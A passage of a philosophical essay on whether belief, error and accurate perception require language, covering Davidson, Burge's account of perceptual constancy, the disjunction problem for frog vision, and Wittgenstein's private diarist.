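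Roskies infers that the infants compare what they expected with what they see, and give priority to what they see. She thinks this is essentially what it takes to recognise that beliefs can fail to match the world. That seems too generous, because the navigation system also compares a stored representation with incoming data and gives priority to the data. The infants may well do more than that, but their longer looking doesn't show it. Roskies also notes that Susan Carey, in work unpublished at the time, questions the interpretation of some of the evidence for attitudes in animals and infants.

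Davidson could therefore accept Wynn's results and say that the infants were not surprised in his sense. But he would then need another way to tell which creatures have the concept of belief. If he accepted only speech as evidence, observations of infants and animals could never count against his view, and the coin example would no longer be an independent reason to think that belief and language go together.

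On the third reading, which lies between these two, a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute representational states to itself or others. A weak form of this ability might be knowing what another animal can see. Roskies cites experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in which low-ranking primates approached food near a dominant male only if he couldn't see it. If this is enough for the concept of belief, then language isn't necessary. A stronger form is attributing beliefs, understood as states that represent the world and help to explain what others do. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that nonhuman animals can do this, and she allows that it may require language. But she sees no good reason to think that a creature needs this stronger ability to have beliefs. It seems more natural to suppose that a creature must be able to believe things before it can believe things about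 its beliefs.

Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them. A believer may need the concept in a thin sense, and having it in a rich sense may require language, but it doesn't follow that a believer needs language. This is a convincing reply to Davidson's argument that belief requires language. It is a weaker reply to the claim that believers need some idea of error, because Roskies argues that infants and animals have this idea in the thin sense. She doesn't argue that they could have beliefs without it.

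### Two creatures and one object

Davidson recognised that he had not proved that the idea of objective truth depends on language. He writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this", and offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the earth could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. If he could move, he could triangulate by taking a second line of sight and finding where the two lines crossed. Davidson thinks we get our sense of objectivity from a similar triangulation, in which the two lines come from two creatures.

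He uses triangulation to explain two things, one of which is what a thought is about. A child learns to say "table" when a table is in front of her. The table causes her to say it, but so do the light reaching her eyes from the table and the activity of her nerves. If the same light reached her without a table, she would say the same thing. Why do we take her to be responding to tables and not to patterns of light?

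Davidson answers that the adult teaching the child also responds to tables and finds it natural to group them together. The adult also finds the child's various utterances of "table" alike. If we trace the causes of the child's response and the adult's, they meet at the table. Davidson holds that a creature considered alone would have no such meeting point, and he stresses that there would then be no answer to what it was responding to, rather than an answer we couldn't find out.

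The other question is how anyone gets the idea of a mistake. Suppose two creatures have often responded to the same things in each other's company. Each has learned to connect the other's reactions with the objects that cause them, so when one reacts, the other expects the object. Davidson mentions monkeys that make different sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond to these sounds by climbing, running or hiding. Now and then a monkey will presumably give the eagle call when there is no eagle. The listener then expects an eagle that isn't there, and this gives the idea of error something to apply to.

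Davidson doesn't think that such a failure gives the monkeys the idea. Fish in a school also respond to one another and to their surroundings, but he credits neither fish nor monkeys with judgements. To take advantage of the situation, two creatures must know that they are responding to the same thing. Davidson brings in language because he thinks they can know this only by communicating thoughts that may be true or false.

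Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, objects that communication doesn't single out one common cause. Suppose two people watching television together respond alike to what they see. Their responses have a common cause in the screen, but also in the light just in front of it, the cable box at the edge of the yard, the television station and ultimately the Big Bang. Davidson suggested elsewhere that the relevant cause is the nearest one they share. Here that would be the light, which neither of them is thinking about.

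They could clear this up by talking. One might say that she means the newsreader and not the picture. But to say this, she must already have a thought about the newsreader, and triangulation was supposed to explain how anyone can have a thought about one thing in particular. Ludwig considers a reply by Claudine Verheggen, who combines the two uses of triangulation. In her view, only people who have the concept of objectivity and talk to each other can settle which causes their words are about. Ludwig points out that if this means they decide what they are thinking about, they must already have definite thoughts. He suggests a more charitable interpretation, on which we can credit people with definite thoughts and the concept of objectivity only together, and only when their behaviour as a whole makes sense as communication.

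That avoids the circle, but it still gives no argument that a solitary creature could not have thoughts about definite things. Ludwig notes that someone alone can also compare her responses to similar causes. She can look at a table, turn away and look back, or touch it while looking at it. If it is unclear which part of the causal chain she is responding to, it seems no clearer for two creatures that merely react to each other.

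It is also unclear that the idea of error applies only where people communicate. Ludwig gives the example of someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble and goes over it again. A woman whose new shelf is too long for the alcove can find out that she added the measurements wrongly without consulting anyone. Davidson could reply that she has the idea of a wrong answer only because other people taught her arithmetic. But then his claim is about how we acquire the idea, and he would need evidence or a further argument to show that nobody could acquire it another way.

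Roskies also argues that another creature's reaction can show me that I have made a mistake only if I take that creature to be part of the world, and not just part of how things seem to me. So I would need some idea of an independent world before I could learn about my mistakes from the creature. Davidson might answer that the idea of an independent world and the idea of error develop together, as he thinks they do in children. Disagreement with others is a plausible way to become aware of one's mistakes, but the arguments so far don't establish that it is the only way.

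### Being in error and conceiving of error

A state's being in error is different from its owner's being able to think of it as in error. The two are easy to confuse in Davidson's work because he holds that a belief cannot be in error unless its owner can think of beliefs as being in error. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, a note for students, imagines monkeys that are especially vulnerable to lions. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and a second monkey is there to notice the difference. Explaining Davidson's view, Murphy says that a lone monkey might make mistakes but could not realise it. This grants the lone monkey errors without an idea of error. Strictly, Davidson has to say that the lone monkey behaved disastrously but believed nothing false.

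His best reason for saying so is about what it takes to have a concept. Davidson points out that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but denies that they have the concept of a cat. To have the concept, he says, one must understand what it would be to misapply it, that is, to judge that something is a cat when it isn't. Suppose a mouse runs away from a cat-shaped cushion. If it runs from anything of roughly that shape, its internal state may be about shapes of that kind and not cats, in which case it has made no mistake. To say that it mistook the cushion for a cat, we need some reason to think that the state is about cats. A mouse that could think "that wasn't a cat after all" would give us one.

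This is a problem for anyone who thinks that animals can be in error, but Davidson's solution isn't the only possible one. A child who says "I goed to the park" has made a mistake in English, though she may have no idea that verbs have correct forms. The standard she violates comes from other speakers, so the example doesn't show that a creature on its own could be subject to one. It does show that the standard need not come from the understanding of the one who makes the mistake. Tyler Burge argues that in perception the standard comes neither from the perceiver's understanding nor from other people.

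Someone can also think about beliefs without having a conception of error. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, distinguishes appreciating that people's beliefs differ from understanding what it is for a belief to be false. Suppose that Molly believes it is raining and Tom believes it isn't. Someone might know what each of them believes, and predict that Molly will take an umbrella and Tom won't, without thinking that one of them must be wrong. Butterfill compares this person to someone who can follow city maps but doesn't know why they work. She can tell good maps from bad ones by whether they get her where she wants to go, but she doesn't understand that the good ones do this because they represent the city accurately.

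If such a person is possible, we should be careful about what we infer from animals that keep track of what others see or know. They may be using differences between individuals to predict behaviour, as when a primate waits until a rival can't see the food. That skill would be useful even if they never thought of any individual as mistaken.

Which requirement is right matters for self-reports. A parrot might learn to say "hungry" when it hasn't eaten for several hours. Davidson says of a mouse trained to say "cheese" that the word would have no meaning in its mouth, and he would presumably say the same of the parrot. On this view, a parrot that says "hungry" straight after a large meal has made no report, so it can't have made an incorrect one. If its owner responds by filling the bowl, only the owner has made a mistake.

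If Davidson is right, a system without the idea of error makes no reports about itself, even if its signals track its states perfectly. We could ask whether the parrot's word matched its hunger, but not whether the parrot was right about being hungry.

The consequence for people is much less severe. Davidson says that beliefs about our own beliefs can be wrong, and that their truth is independent of our believing them. A man who finds his pocket empty may say he suspected as much, although a minute earlier he was offering to pay with the coin. His report is sincere, but it is false because he had no such suspicion then, whatever he now believes about it.

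If a state can be in error without its owner conceiving of error, then the parrot's "hungry" might be an incorrect report too. Something would still have to make the word a report of hunger, and not just a way of getting seeds or an effect of hunger, as a flushed face is an effect of anger. But the parrot would not have to understand what made it a report.

Even then, someone who can think of her reports as mistaken can do things the parrot can't. A woman who says "I'm angry with you" and then "no, I'm just tired" has withdrawn her first statement and now thinks it was false when she made it. If the parrot says "hungry" and later falls silent, we can't tell from the silence whether it has changed its mind about having been hungry or is no longer hungry.

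## Animals that perceive without any idea of error

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that many animals can perceive things accurately or inaccurately even though they have no language, no concept of belief and no grasp of the difference between how things look and how they are. If he is right, Davidson's requirement fails for at least perceptual states.

According to Burge (2009), in *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2009*, perception represents the physical world even in animals that almost surely have no propositional attitudes, such as beliefs. Perception has a simpler structure than these attitudes. In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge compares a perceptual state to the phrase "that F" rather than to a whole sentence. The state picks out a particular thing and attributes something to it, such as a shape or a colour. Coliva (2012) explains in *Critical notice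 of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge* that both parts can fail. There may be nothing to pick out, or the thing may not have the attributed shape. A frog could therefore misperceive the size of a fly without believing anything about the fly.

### The view Burge attacks

Burge calls the view he opposes individual representationalism. On this view, someone can represent ordinary physical things objectively through the senses only if she can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible. To see a table as a solid object, for example, she might have to understand that objects continue to exist unseen, or know what would make this table the same one she saw yesterday.

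Burge finds the view in two groups of philosophers. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and others held that we are directly aware only of sense data, such as patches of colour, and can represent a table only by constructing a description of it from them. The later group is mainly Strawson, Evans, W. V. Quine and Davidson, and Coliva lists Burge's charges against them. Strawson and Evans required, among other things, a comprehensive spatial framework and a contrast between how things seem and how they are. Quine thought that a creature needed language to single out objects, because only language lets us say when we have one object and when we have two. Davidson recognised nothing between bare discrimination and fully fledged thought.

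Burge replies that a perceiver need not represent the conditions that make its perception possible. The planets move according to Kepler's laws without representing them, and he thinks the same is true of vision and its laws. As Schwarz puts it in *Review of Tyler Burge*, an organism can attribute properties to an object without knowing what it takes for something to be that object.

Strawson could reply that he was describing what Hero can think, not what a frog can perceive. This defence helps Davidson less, because his view doesn't allow for a creature that represents the world without thinking about it.

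### How a man can look the wrong height

Suppose a man 1.8 metres tall stands 5 metres from a viewer. From head to foot, he fills about 20 degrees of her visual field. When he moves back to 10 metres, he fills only about 10 degrees, and his image on her retina is about half as tall, but he doesn't seem to shrink. This is size constancy, one of many perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same although the stimulation of the sense organs varies a great deal.

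The viewer could not work out the man's height from the angle alone. A child 0.9 metres tall would fill the same 10 degrees at 5 metres, and so would a 3.6-metre statue at 20 metres. The same stimulation could have many different causes, which Burge calls the underdetermination problem. The visual system can solve the problem here by combining the angle with information about distance. If an object is centred at eye level, its height is 2*d* × tan(*θ*/2), where *d* is its distance and *θ* is the angle it fills. At 10 metres, the man's angle of 10.3 degrees gives the correct height of 1.8 metres.

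Now suppose that misleading distance cues cause the visual system to place him at 8 metres. The same angle now gives a height of 1.44 metres, about that of an eleven-year-old. The visual system doesn't calculate in metres, but the viewer's perceptual state attributes a height to the man, and it is inaccurate because he isn't that height. She doesn't have to think about appearances or compare her present view with an earlier one, and she may never discover the mistake.

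Frogs seem to have a version of this capacity. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote Peter Schulte's summary of the research. Early researchers thought that certain cells in the frog's retina, which respond to small dark moving spots, were almost solely responsible for its feeding, and called them "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually don't try to eat a large, distant object that casts a small spot on the retina, but do respond to a small, nearby object that casts a large one. A frog's feeding therefore depends, at least roughly, on the size of the object rather than the size of the spot.

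Other constancies use different cues. *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (Altschul, 2015) describes how we see a surface as having the same lightness all over when part of it is in shadow. The light reaching the eye changes at the edge of the shadow, but it would also change at the edge of an ink spill. A blurred border tends to indicate a shadow, and so does a change in light intensity of more than ten to one. The visual system follows such regularities, which Burge calls formation principles, and the viewer need not know any of them. If a spotlight with a very sharp edge shines on a pavement, the lit part may look like a different material or colour.

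Burge uses anti-individualism to explain why this is an error and not just an unusual response. Anti-individualism is the view that what kind of mental state an individual is in depends partly on the individual's relations to a wider environment. Where our visual system evolved, blurred borders generally went with shadows, and sharp borders with changes in the surface. Our ancestors' interactions with surfaces and shadows helped to determine what the system's states represent. The standard of accuracy comes from this history, so it can apply to a perceiver who has never learned or understood it.

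Similarly, the mouse may see the cat-shaped cushion only as a body of a certain size and shape. In that case it hasn't mistaken the cushion for a cat, but it could still be wrong about the cushion's size.

### Peacocke on why seeing it so doesn't make it so

The viewer sees the man as 1.44 metres tall, but that doesn't make him that height. Her perception therefore has minimal objectivity, which Peacocke (2009) attributed to perceptual states as well as judgements.

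Peacocke explains this by asking what gives a state its content. *Grounding objectivity* (Thompson, 2025) quotes his account of judgements. The content of the judgement that Sarah has red hair combines a concept of Sarah with a concept of having red hair, and each concept has a condition that something must meet to be what the concept refers to. The judgement is true if the person has the property. Peacocke thinks that rules of this kind make the concepts the ones they are, so anyone who makes this judgement is subject to them. The rules make the truth of the judgement depend on Sarah's hair, and judging that it is red doesn't change its colour.

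Peacocke allows for special cases, such as "I am thinking", in which the rules that determine what the concepts refer to ensure that making the judgement guarantees its truth. But most judgements about one's own mind don't seem to be like this. If a man judges "I am jealous", "I" refers to him and "jealous" refers to jealousy, so his judgement is true if he is jealous. Making the judgement can't make it true unless being jealous consists partly in judging that one is.

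Thompson points out that people can even wonder whether they feel a pain in the stomach. If thinking so were enough to make it true, they would have nothing to wonder about. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because someone who wonders may only be asking whether "pain" is the right word for what she feels.

Peacocke's explanation of judgement starts from states that already have contents and shows why they can be wrong. It doesn't establish whether a frog's visual states have contents. Burge's account of constancy is meant to settle that.

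### Shivering and seeing

Adams and Maher imagine a man searching the desert for a scorpion. He sees a plastic one and mistakes it for a real one, then gives up and sits on a live one, which stings him. His visual experience of the plastic scorpion is inaccurate, but the pain of the sting is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Burge would explain this difference by saying that vision involves constancies and pain doesn't. Adams and Maher agree that the two experiences differ, but deny that constancy can explain the difference.

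They compare constancy with shivering. Mammals shiver when their core temperature falls too low, so shivering has the function of indicating the fall. An animal could also shiver when its temperature hadn't fallen, so we can already distinguish between an animal shivering and an animal shivering when it should. Burge regards such responses as merely sensory and not as representations, which raises the question of what constancy adds.

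Burge answers that a constancy separates what happens at the sense organs from what is in the world, and so separates appearance from reality. Adams and Maher reply that the image on the retina is as real as the man who casts it. The image isn't an appearance either, because by Burge's own account it doesn't represent anything. A system that responds to the man's height rather than the height of his image has only distinguished one real thing from another.

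They also doubt that variation in the stimulation can matter, because a sphere has the same outline from every direction and it would be odd if we represented cubes but not spheres. This example is less convincing, because the image of a sphere still grows as one approaches it. Burge could also say that someone looking at a sphere is using a capacity that would cope with other changes if they occurred.

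Burge has a better reply to the comparison with shivering, which is that we should credit a state with accuracy conditions only if doing so helps to explain something. We can explain shivering by the animal's temperature, its nerves and the benefit of keeping warm. If it shivers when it is already warm enough, we can say that the response misfired, and calling it inaccurate explains nothing more. But suppose the viewer throws a ball to the man at 10 metres and it lands 2 metres short. We can explain the short throw by saying that she saw him as nearer than he was. The same formation principles explain both her successes and her mistakes. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge said that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

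But this reply makes explanation, rather than constancy, the test of whether a state represents, and people can disagree about what explains what. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr argue in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that Burge misdescribes mainstream psychology. Olin (2016) concludes in *Burge on perception and sensation* that Burge hasn't secured the distinction between perception and mere sensation, despite his detailed study of the science.

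Smell is a hard case for this distinction. Burge thinks that smell and taste have no constancies, so he doesn't count them as perception. Yet a salmon finds its way back to the stream where it hatched partly by smell, through water whose chemistry keeps changing. It seems to recognise the same thing under varying stimulation. Burge points out that, as far as anyone knows, the salmon's sense of smell never gives it both the direction and the distance of anything. But he treats locating things in this way as a sign of perception, not a requirement, and Coliva notes that he doesn't think every perceiver must represent spatial relations. So it is unclear why recognising an odour could not be its own kind of constancy. If we had to locate something to represent it, we could not represent most of our inner states.

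### Does a perceiver have to be able to correct itself?

Adams and Maher draw another objection from the philosopher John Haugeland. Suppose two friends agree that a lamp in the window means the house is empty. The lamp has that meaning only because they agreed on it. Haugeland called this derivative intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. Not all intentionality can be derivative, because there must be some to derive it from. If perception is to explain how a state can be about the world at all, it must have original intentionality.

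Adams and Maher think that this requires being subject to standards of accuracy in one's own right. Someone else has to shut a window that should be shut, but a person who tells himself to shut his mouth is subject to the standard in his own right, because he can change what he does when he fails to meet it. Adams and Maher argue that constancy mechanisms are more like the window. Even when they work normally, they tend to make predictable mistakes, which psychologists call under-constancy. For example, the man at 10 metres may look slightly smaller than he did at 5 because the size of his retinal image still has some influence. The mechanism can't respond to this mistake, so Adams and Maher conclude that, by itself, it isn't accurate or inaccurate in the required sense.

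They don't require a perceiver to correct every error, or even to recognise its errors, and they deny that it must be able to represent what would make its perceptions accurate. Their requirement is therefore weaker than Davidson's. They suggest that vervets, monkeys with alarm calls like the ones Davidson mentions, might meet it. Some evidence indicates that adults punish infants for false alarms and reward correct ones, though other researchers have reservations about that evidence. If adults do this, what a vervet sees may be subject to a standard of accuracy that the vervets themselves enforce.

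The vervets make a good case for self-correcting groups, but they also raise a difficulty. An adult can punish a false eagle call only if it can tell that no eagle is there. It presumably tells by looking, so it must already see the sky more or less accurately before the punishment can teach anything. Adams and Maher could answer that the practice of correction gives all the monkeys' experiences their standard at once, as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal. But the adult's punishment doesn't determine whether an eagle is there.

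Burge would reject the requirement anyway. According to Coliva, he thinks accuracy is a natural norm that follows from what perception is for, and that the perceiver need not appreciate this norm. This last point seems right, because a mistake has to exist before anyone can correct it. But that doesn't explain where the standard of accuracy comes from, and a causal history may not be enough to supply one.

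### What the frog gets wrong

A frog will snap at a small dark pellet as readily as at a fly, and it seems natural to say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly. But if a state of the frog's visual system represents whatever regularly causes it, this state should represent flies-or-pellets, since both cause it, and the frog is right both times. Anything else that caused the state would also become part of what it represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, its modern form in 1984. It threatens any theory on which what a state represents depends on its causes, because the theory may leave no way for the state to be wrong.

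Some philosophers try to solve the problem with teleological theories, which appeal to biological function. A heart that doesn't pump blood is malfunctioning, because pumping blood helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. Fred Dretske similarly proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when they caught food, so the state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error. Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system can respond to. On her account, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a moving pellet is not in error. Appealing to natural selection therefore allows for mistakes, but doesn't by itself settle whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

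Fodor doubts that evolution can determine whether a frog's perception represents just flies or both flies and pellets. In a pond where pellets are rare compared with flies, snapping at either would feed a frog just as well as snapping only at flies, so evolution would not favour one description over the other.

Burge makes a different objection, that a state can be useful without being accurate. An animal whose predator detector often goes off for no reason may live longer than one with a more accurate detector, and running from nothing might even keep it fit, so the error itself can benefit the animal. This example doesn't refute teleology, though. We deliberately make smoke alarms oversensitive because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fire, but an alarm that goes off over burnt toast has still failed to indicate a fire. Similarly, a detector can have the function of indicating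 predators even if selection has tolerated or encouraged false alarms.

Burge looks for the description of what the frog represents that best fits the biology and psychology. Altschul reports that Burge rules out the light between the fly and the frog, because the frog's constancies would then make no sense. He also rules out brief temporal slices of flies, which don't help to explain how frogs feed. He thinks there is some support for saying that the frog represents a moving body of a certain size and shape. On this view, if the pellet is moving and is the right size and shape, the frog sees it accurately, even though it then swallows something useless. The frog would misperceive the pellet if it saw it as smaller or closer than it was.

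Altschul argues that this still doesn't explain how the frog can be wrong. Someone could arrange a series of stationary objects so that they looked to the frog like one moving body. We would want to say that the frog misperceived them, but if its state represents a moving body *or* a series that looks like one, the frog is correct. Burge has explained why the state is about bodies and not about other things that accompany them, but not why its content can't include every possible source of error.

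Altschul defends Burge with a thought experiment. Fred lives in our world, where a sharp border usually indicates a change in a surface. Twin Fred is exactly like him, but comes from a world where light behaves differently and a sharp border usually indicates a shadow. Someone secretly moves Twin Fred to our world, and both men look at the wet corner of a paving stone. Altschul says Fred correctly sees a change in the surface, while Twin Fred, whose visual system evolved to respond to shadows, wrongly sees the stone as uniform. If the content of each man's state included a second option to cover unusual causes, both would be right. Altschul concludes that anyone who accepts anti-individualism must reject contents of this kind.

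The example illustrates how history could determine whether a perception is accurate. But it probably won't persuade someone who doubts that perceptions can be wrong, because she will deny that Twin Fred is wrong. Altschul claims only that such contents conflict with Burge's anti-individualism.

Burge's discussion of faces in *Reply to Block* suggests a reply that depends less on what we want to say about Twin Fred. We can recognise a face from a rough sketch, or when a hand partly covers it. The shapes that lead us to see faces may have little in common geometrically, but Burge denies that they are just a disjunction, because their connection with faces explains why we group them together. "A moving body or a series that looks like one" seems to have no such explanation. Its only purpose is to make the frog right every time. This disjunction would also make the frog's behaviour harder to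 understand. If a frog sees a fly as nearer than it is and its tongue falls short, we can explain the miss by saying that the frog represented the wrong distance. If we added the true distance as another option, the state would be accurate, but we would then have to explain why the frog aimed for one distance and not the other.

### Constancy turned inward

Burge's examples mostly concern things outside the perceiver, but he allows that a perceiver can represent its own body, and he counts proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, as a form of perception. Suppose I hold out my arm with my eyes closed and someone places a heavy book in my hand. My muscles have to work harder, but if I keep the arm still, it may feel as though it is in the same place. That would be a constancy about a state of my body. If my arm slowly sank without my noticing, I would be wrong about where it was.

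In the interview, Burge says that pains and tickles, unlike perceptions, are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate. This leaves open whether something else, such as a judgement about a pain, can represent the pain accurately or inaccurately. The man's height doesn't represent anything either, but the viewer can still get it wrong.

We can ask whether any internal monitor has something like constancy. The parrot's monitor might make it say "hungry" whenever its stomach is empty. The word would then depend on a single signal, and we would have little reason to connect it with hunger rather than with the stretching of the stomach wall. But suppose the parrot says "hungry" whenever it is short of energy, whether its stomach is empty or full of water and whether the day is warm or cold, and stops once it has absorbed enough food. Its report would then stay the same while the signals varied,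 and change when its energy supply changed. If tasty seeds that provided no energy silenced the parrot, we could say that its monitor was wrong about its energy, even if the parrot had no idea of being wrong.

A constant reading is easy to produce, since the needle of a broken fuel gauge never moves. A working gauge may also keep its needle steady by averaging out the movement of the fuel as the car turns. A more elaborate gauge could measure the car's tilt and correct for it, and so give the same reading on a hill as on level ground. If the tilt sensor failed, the gauge would give the wrong reading, much as the viewer sees the wrong height when her visual system misjudges the distance. Few people would say that the gauge perceives fuel. Burge can explain its readings by its circuits and its designers' purposes, without supposing that it has a psychology. But the gauge makes it harder to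 believe that compensating for varying signals is enough for representation.

If an animal's internal monitor compensated in this way, the pattern of its successes and failures would still give us a reason to say that the monitor was about the animal's energy and not about its stomach. Adams and Maher's objection to Burge helps here, because if the distance to the cause of a response isn't what matters, then a state's being inside the animal doesn't prevent the animal from representing it.

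To find out whether a monitor has this kind of constancy, we would have to vary the signals while the state stayed the same, and then vary the state. That requires a way to identify the state without relying on the monitor's output. We can measure the man with a tape measure, and a vet could test the parrot's blood. It is less obvious how we could identify a sensation that only the subject notices.

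## The diary of a private sensation

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines writing "S" in a calendar every day he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can know what the sensation is, and it has no natural outward expression such as a groan or a wince. He argues that under these conditions the entries are neither correct nor incorrect.

Unlike the frog or the parrot, the diarist is an adult who speaks a language and knows what a mistake is. If Wittgenstein is right, even the diarist can sincerely try to report an inner state and produce something with no correctness condition.

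"S" is supposed to belong to a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it. A secret code isn't private in this sense. Samuel Pepys hid parts of his diary in a kind of code, but later readers worked it out.

The diarist can't define "S" in ordinary words, because then other people could understand it. Nor can he point to the sensation with his finger. All he can do is concentrate on it while he writes the sign, and so impress the connection on his memory. Some days later he feels something, takes it to be the same sensation and writes "S" again. We can set out Wittgenstein's argument about this second entry in four steps:

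1. The entry is correct only if the present sensation is the same in kind as the one the diarist named.
2. Nothing determines what counts as the same kind except the diarist's impression that it is the same.
3. So there is no difference between the entry's being correct and its seeming correct to him.
4. Where there is no such difference, an entry is neither correct nor incorrect.

In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and this means only that we can't talk about "right" here.

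"I am thinking" is correct whenever anyone judges it, because thinking it makes it true. It still has a definite condition for being true, since it is false of a person in a dreamless sleep. "S" has no such condition, so the last step doesn't show that the diarist is always correct. Wittgenstein compares a man who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. The man hasn't got his height wrong, because he hasn't given a height.

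### What the diarist lacks

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Many commentators have thought the diarist's trouble is that he may have forgotten what the original sensation was like and has nothing to check his memory against. Wittgenstein does discuss someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to picture the page of the timetable. This helps only if the picture is accurate. If there were no way to test the picture, he says, relying on it would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

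On this reading the argument is weak. Suppose two friends name a tree in a wood, and the next day both pick out the wrong tree. They are wrong even if they never find out. Defenders of Wittgenstein used to answer that the friends could find out, perhaps from a photograph, whereas the diarist never could. But an error can exist even if nobody can discover it, such as a wrong guess about a coin toss that nobody saw.

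According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny first showed that this reading mistakes what the diarist has to remember. The diarist has to remember what "S" means, which is different from applying it correctly every time. The entry goes further than Kenny, to the question of whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning he could remember or forget.

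Suppose the original sensation was a dull pressure behind his left eye. The next week he has a sharp pressure in the same place, and the week after that a dull one behind his right eye. Which of these is S? On the first day he attended to the dullness, the pressure and the place together, and concentrating harder would not have told him which of them mattered to the meaning of S. Someone who points at two nuts and says "two" has a similar problem, because the listener may think that "two" is a name for nuts. The speaker can add that he means the number. The diarist could likewise tell himself that he means the quality of the sensation, wherever it occurs, but then he is using the words "quality" and "sensation", which he shares with other people. Wittgenstein says that even calling it "something" would borrow from the common language.

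On this account, naming a sensation requires a practice that already determines what sort of thing the name is for. The diarist has no such practice, so he never set a standard that he could later forget.

A defender of the diarist could reply that some sensations are alike, as some animals are, whether or not anyone has a word for the likeness. The diarist would need only to attend to one example, and the likeness would determine which other sensations count as "S". If the likeness consists in a state of his nervous system, a neurologist could in principle discover it, and "S" isn't private. If nobody else could ever detect it, Wittgenstein hasn't shown that there are no such likenesses. But the diarist's sensations would still be alike in several ways, and we would still need to know what makes "S" stand for one of these and not another.

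Saul Kripke put the difficulty more generally in a book of 1982. Suppose a woman has never added any number as large as 57. All the sums she has done fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an invented operation that Kripke calls "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Suppose someone is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. Kripke asks what makes it true that she has always meant addition by "plus", and not quus, a function for which the correct answer here is 5. Her past answers don't settle which she meant. If she says she was following a rule, we can ask the same question about how she understood the rule. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, concludes that no fact about her settles it. We may still say she means addition if she passes the tests her community uses for adding. Nobody can test the diarist's use of "S", so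 nobody is entitled to say that he means anything by it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kripke's version makes the diary superfluous, since the need for a community would already have ruled out a private language. Wittgenstein himself says, straight after stating the paradox about rules, that it rests on a misunderstanding. Kripke's version would also give no special reason to doubt reports about inner states, because its problem is about meaning in general. If no fact about a person determines what she means, this is as true of "pain" and "plus" as it is of "S". The community's agreement entitles people to speak in certain ways, but it doesn't supply the missing fact.

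### Recognition without a check

Ayer (1954), in *Can there be a private language?*, replied that every check ends in something we recognise without a further check. If I test my memory of the timetable by looking at the printed page, I have to trust my eyes and recognise the figures I see. If I check that by asking someone else, I have to recognise the sounds she makes. We can never complete any test unless we may accept some recognition without checking it. Ayer saw no reason why the diarist should not recognise his sensation in the same way.

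He also imagined a Robinson Crusoe who grows up alone on an island and invents names for the birds and plants, and for his own sensations. Crusoe may misapply any of these names, and he has only his senses and memory to correct his mistakes. In *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Garrett uses Crusoe to argue that the diary argument can't be sound, because if relying on one's own memory makes "S" meaningless, it should also make Crusoe's word for a bird meaningless.

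Crusoe can use a word correctly or incorrectly because the birds differ from one another whatever he thinks, and because he acts on his words, for example when he decides which nests to rob. If he uses the word for an edible bird and the bird makes him sick, something has gone wrong, whatever his impression was. A more common explanation is that other people could learn his language if they landed on the island, but it is hard to see how visitors who never arrive could help him use a word correctly today. The Stanford entry accepts that such a Crusoe is possible and that he could define a word by attending to an example.

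Ayer's point about recognition therefore defeats the version of the argument that depends on memory, since we can't demand a check for every act of recognition. But it doesn't explain what the diarist recognises. When I recognise a printed 8, there is already a difference between an 8 and a 3. Ayer assumes a similar difference between S and everything else, but the question was how the diarist could have established one. In *Privacy, Individuation, and Recognition*, Yang (2001) examines Ayer's counter-argument and takes Wittgenstein to be describing a structure of human activity that underlies both language and the operations of consciousness. If there is such a structure, Ayer can't treat recognition as prior to any practice. But the diary can't establish so large a claim, and the success of infants and frogs at sorting things makes it doubtful for recognition in general.

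Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Private Languages*, raised a different objection, that the argument relies on a version of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if someone could find out whether it is true. For the diary, this means that "S" names a kind of sensation only if someone could find out whether a given sensation is of that kind. Few philosophers now accept verificationism, so an argument that depends on it would persuade few people. Clegg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Verification and Private Languages*, complains that commentary on the *Investigations* has made Wittgenstein look unquestionably like a verificationist. Even Rush Rhees, who defended Wittgenstein against Ayer, strengthened that impression.

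Wittgenstein's lectures of 1946–47 provide some evidence about whether he thought a description must be verifiable to have meaning. In them he discussed Lytton Strachey's description of what Queen Victoria was thinking as she died, which Strachey could not have known. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, quotes Peter Geach, who attended the lectures and says that Wittgenstein expressly denied that the description was meaningless because nobody could verify it. According to Geach, Wittgenstein held that it had meaning through its connection with our wider practice of describing people's thoughts, as a move sketched on a few squares of paper has meaning through its connection with chess. But another student's notes on Strachey include the question "If he could not conceivably know, what sense could this have?"

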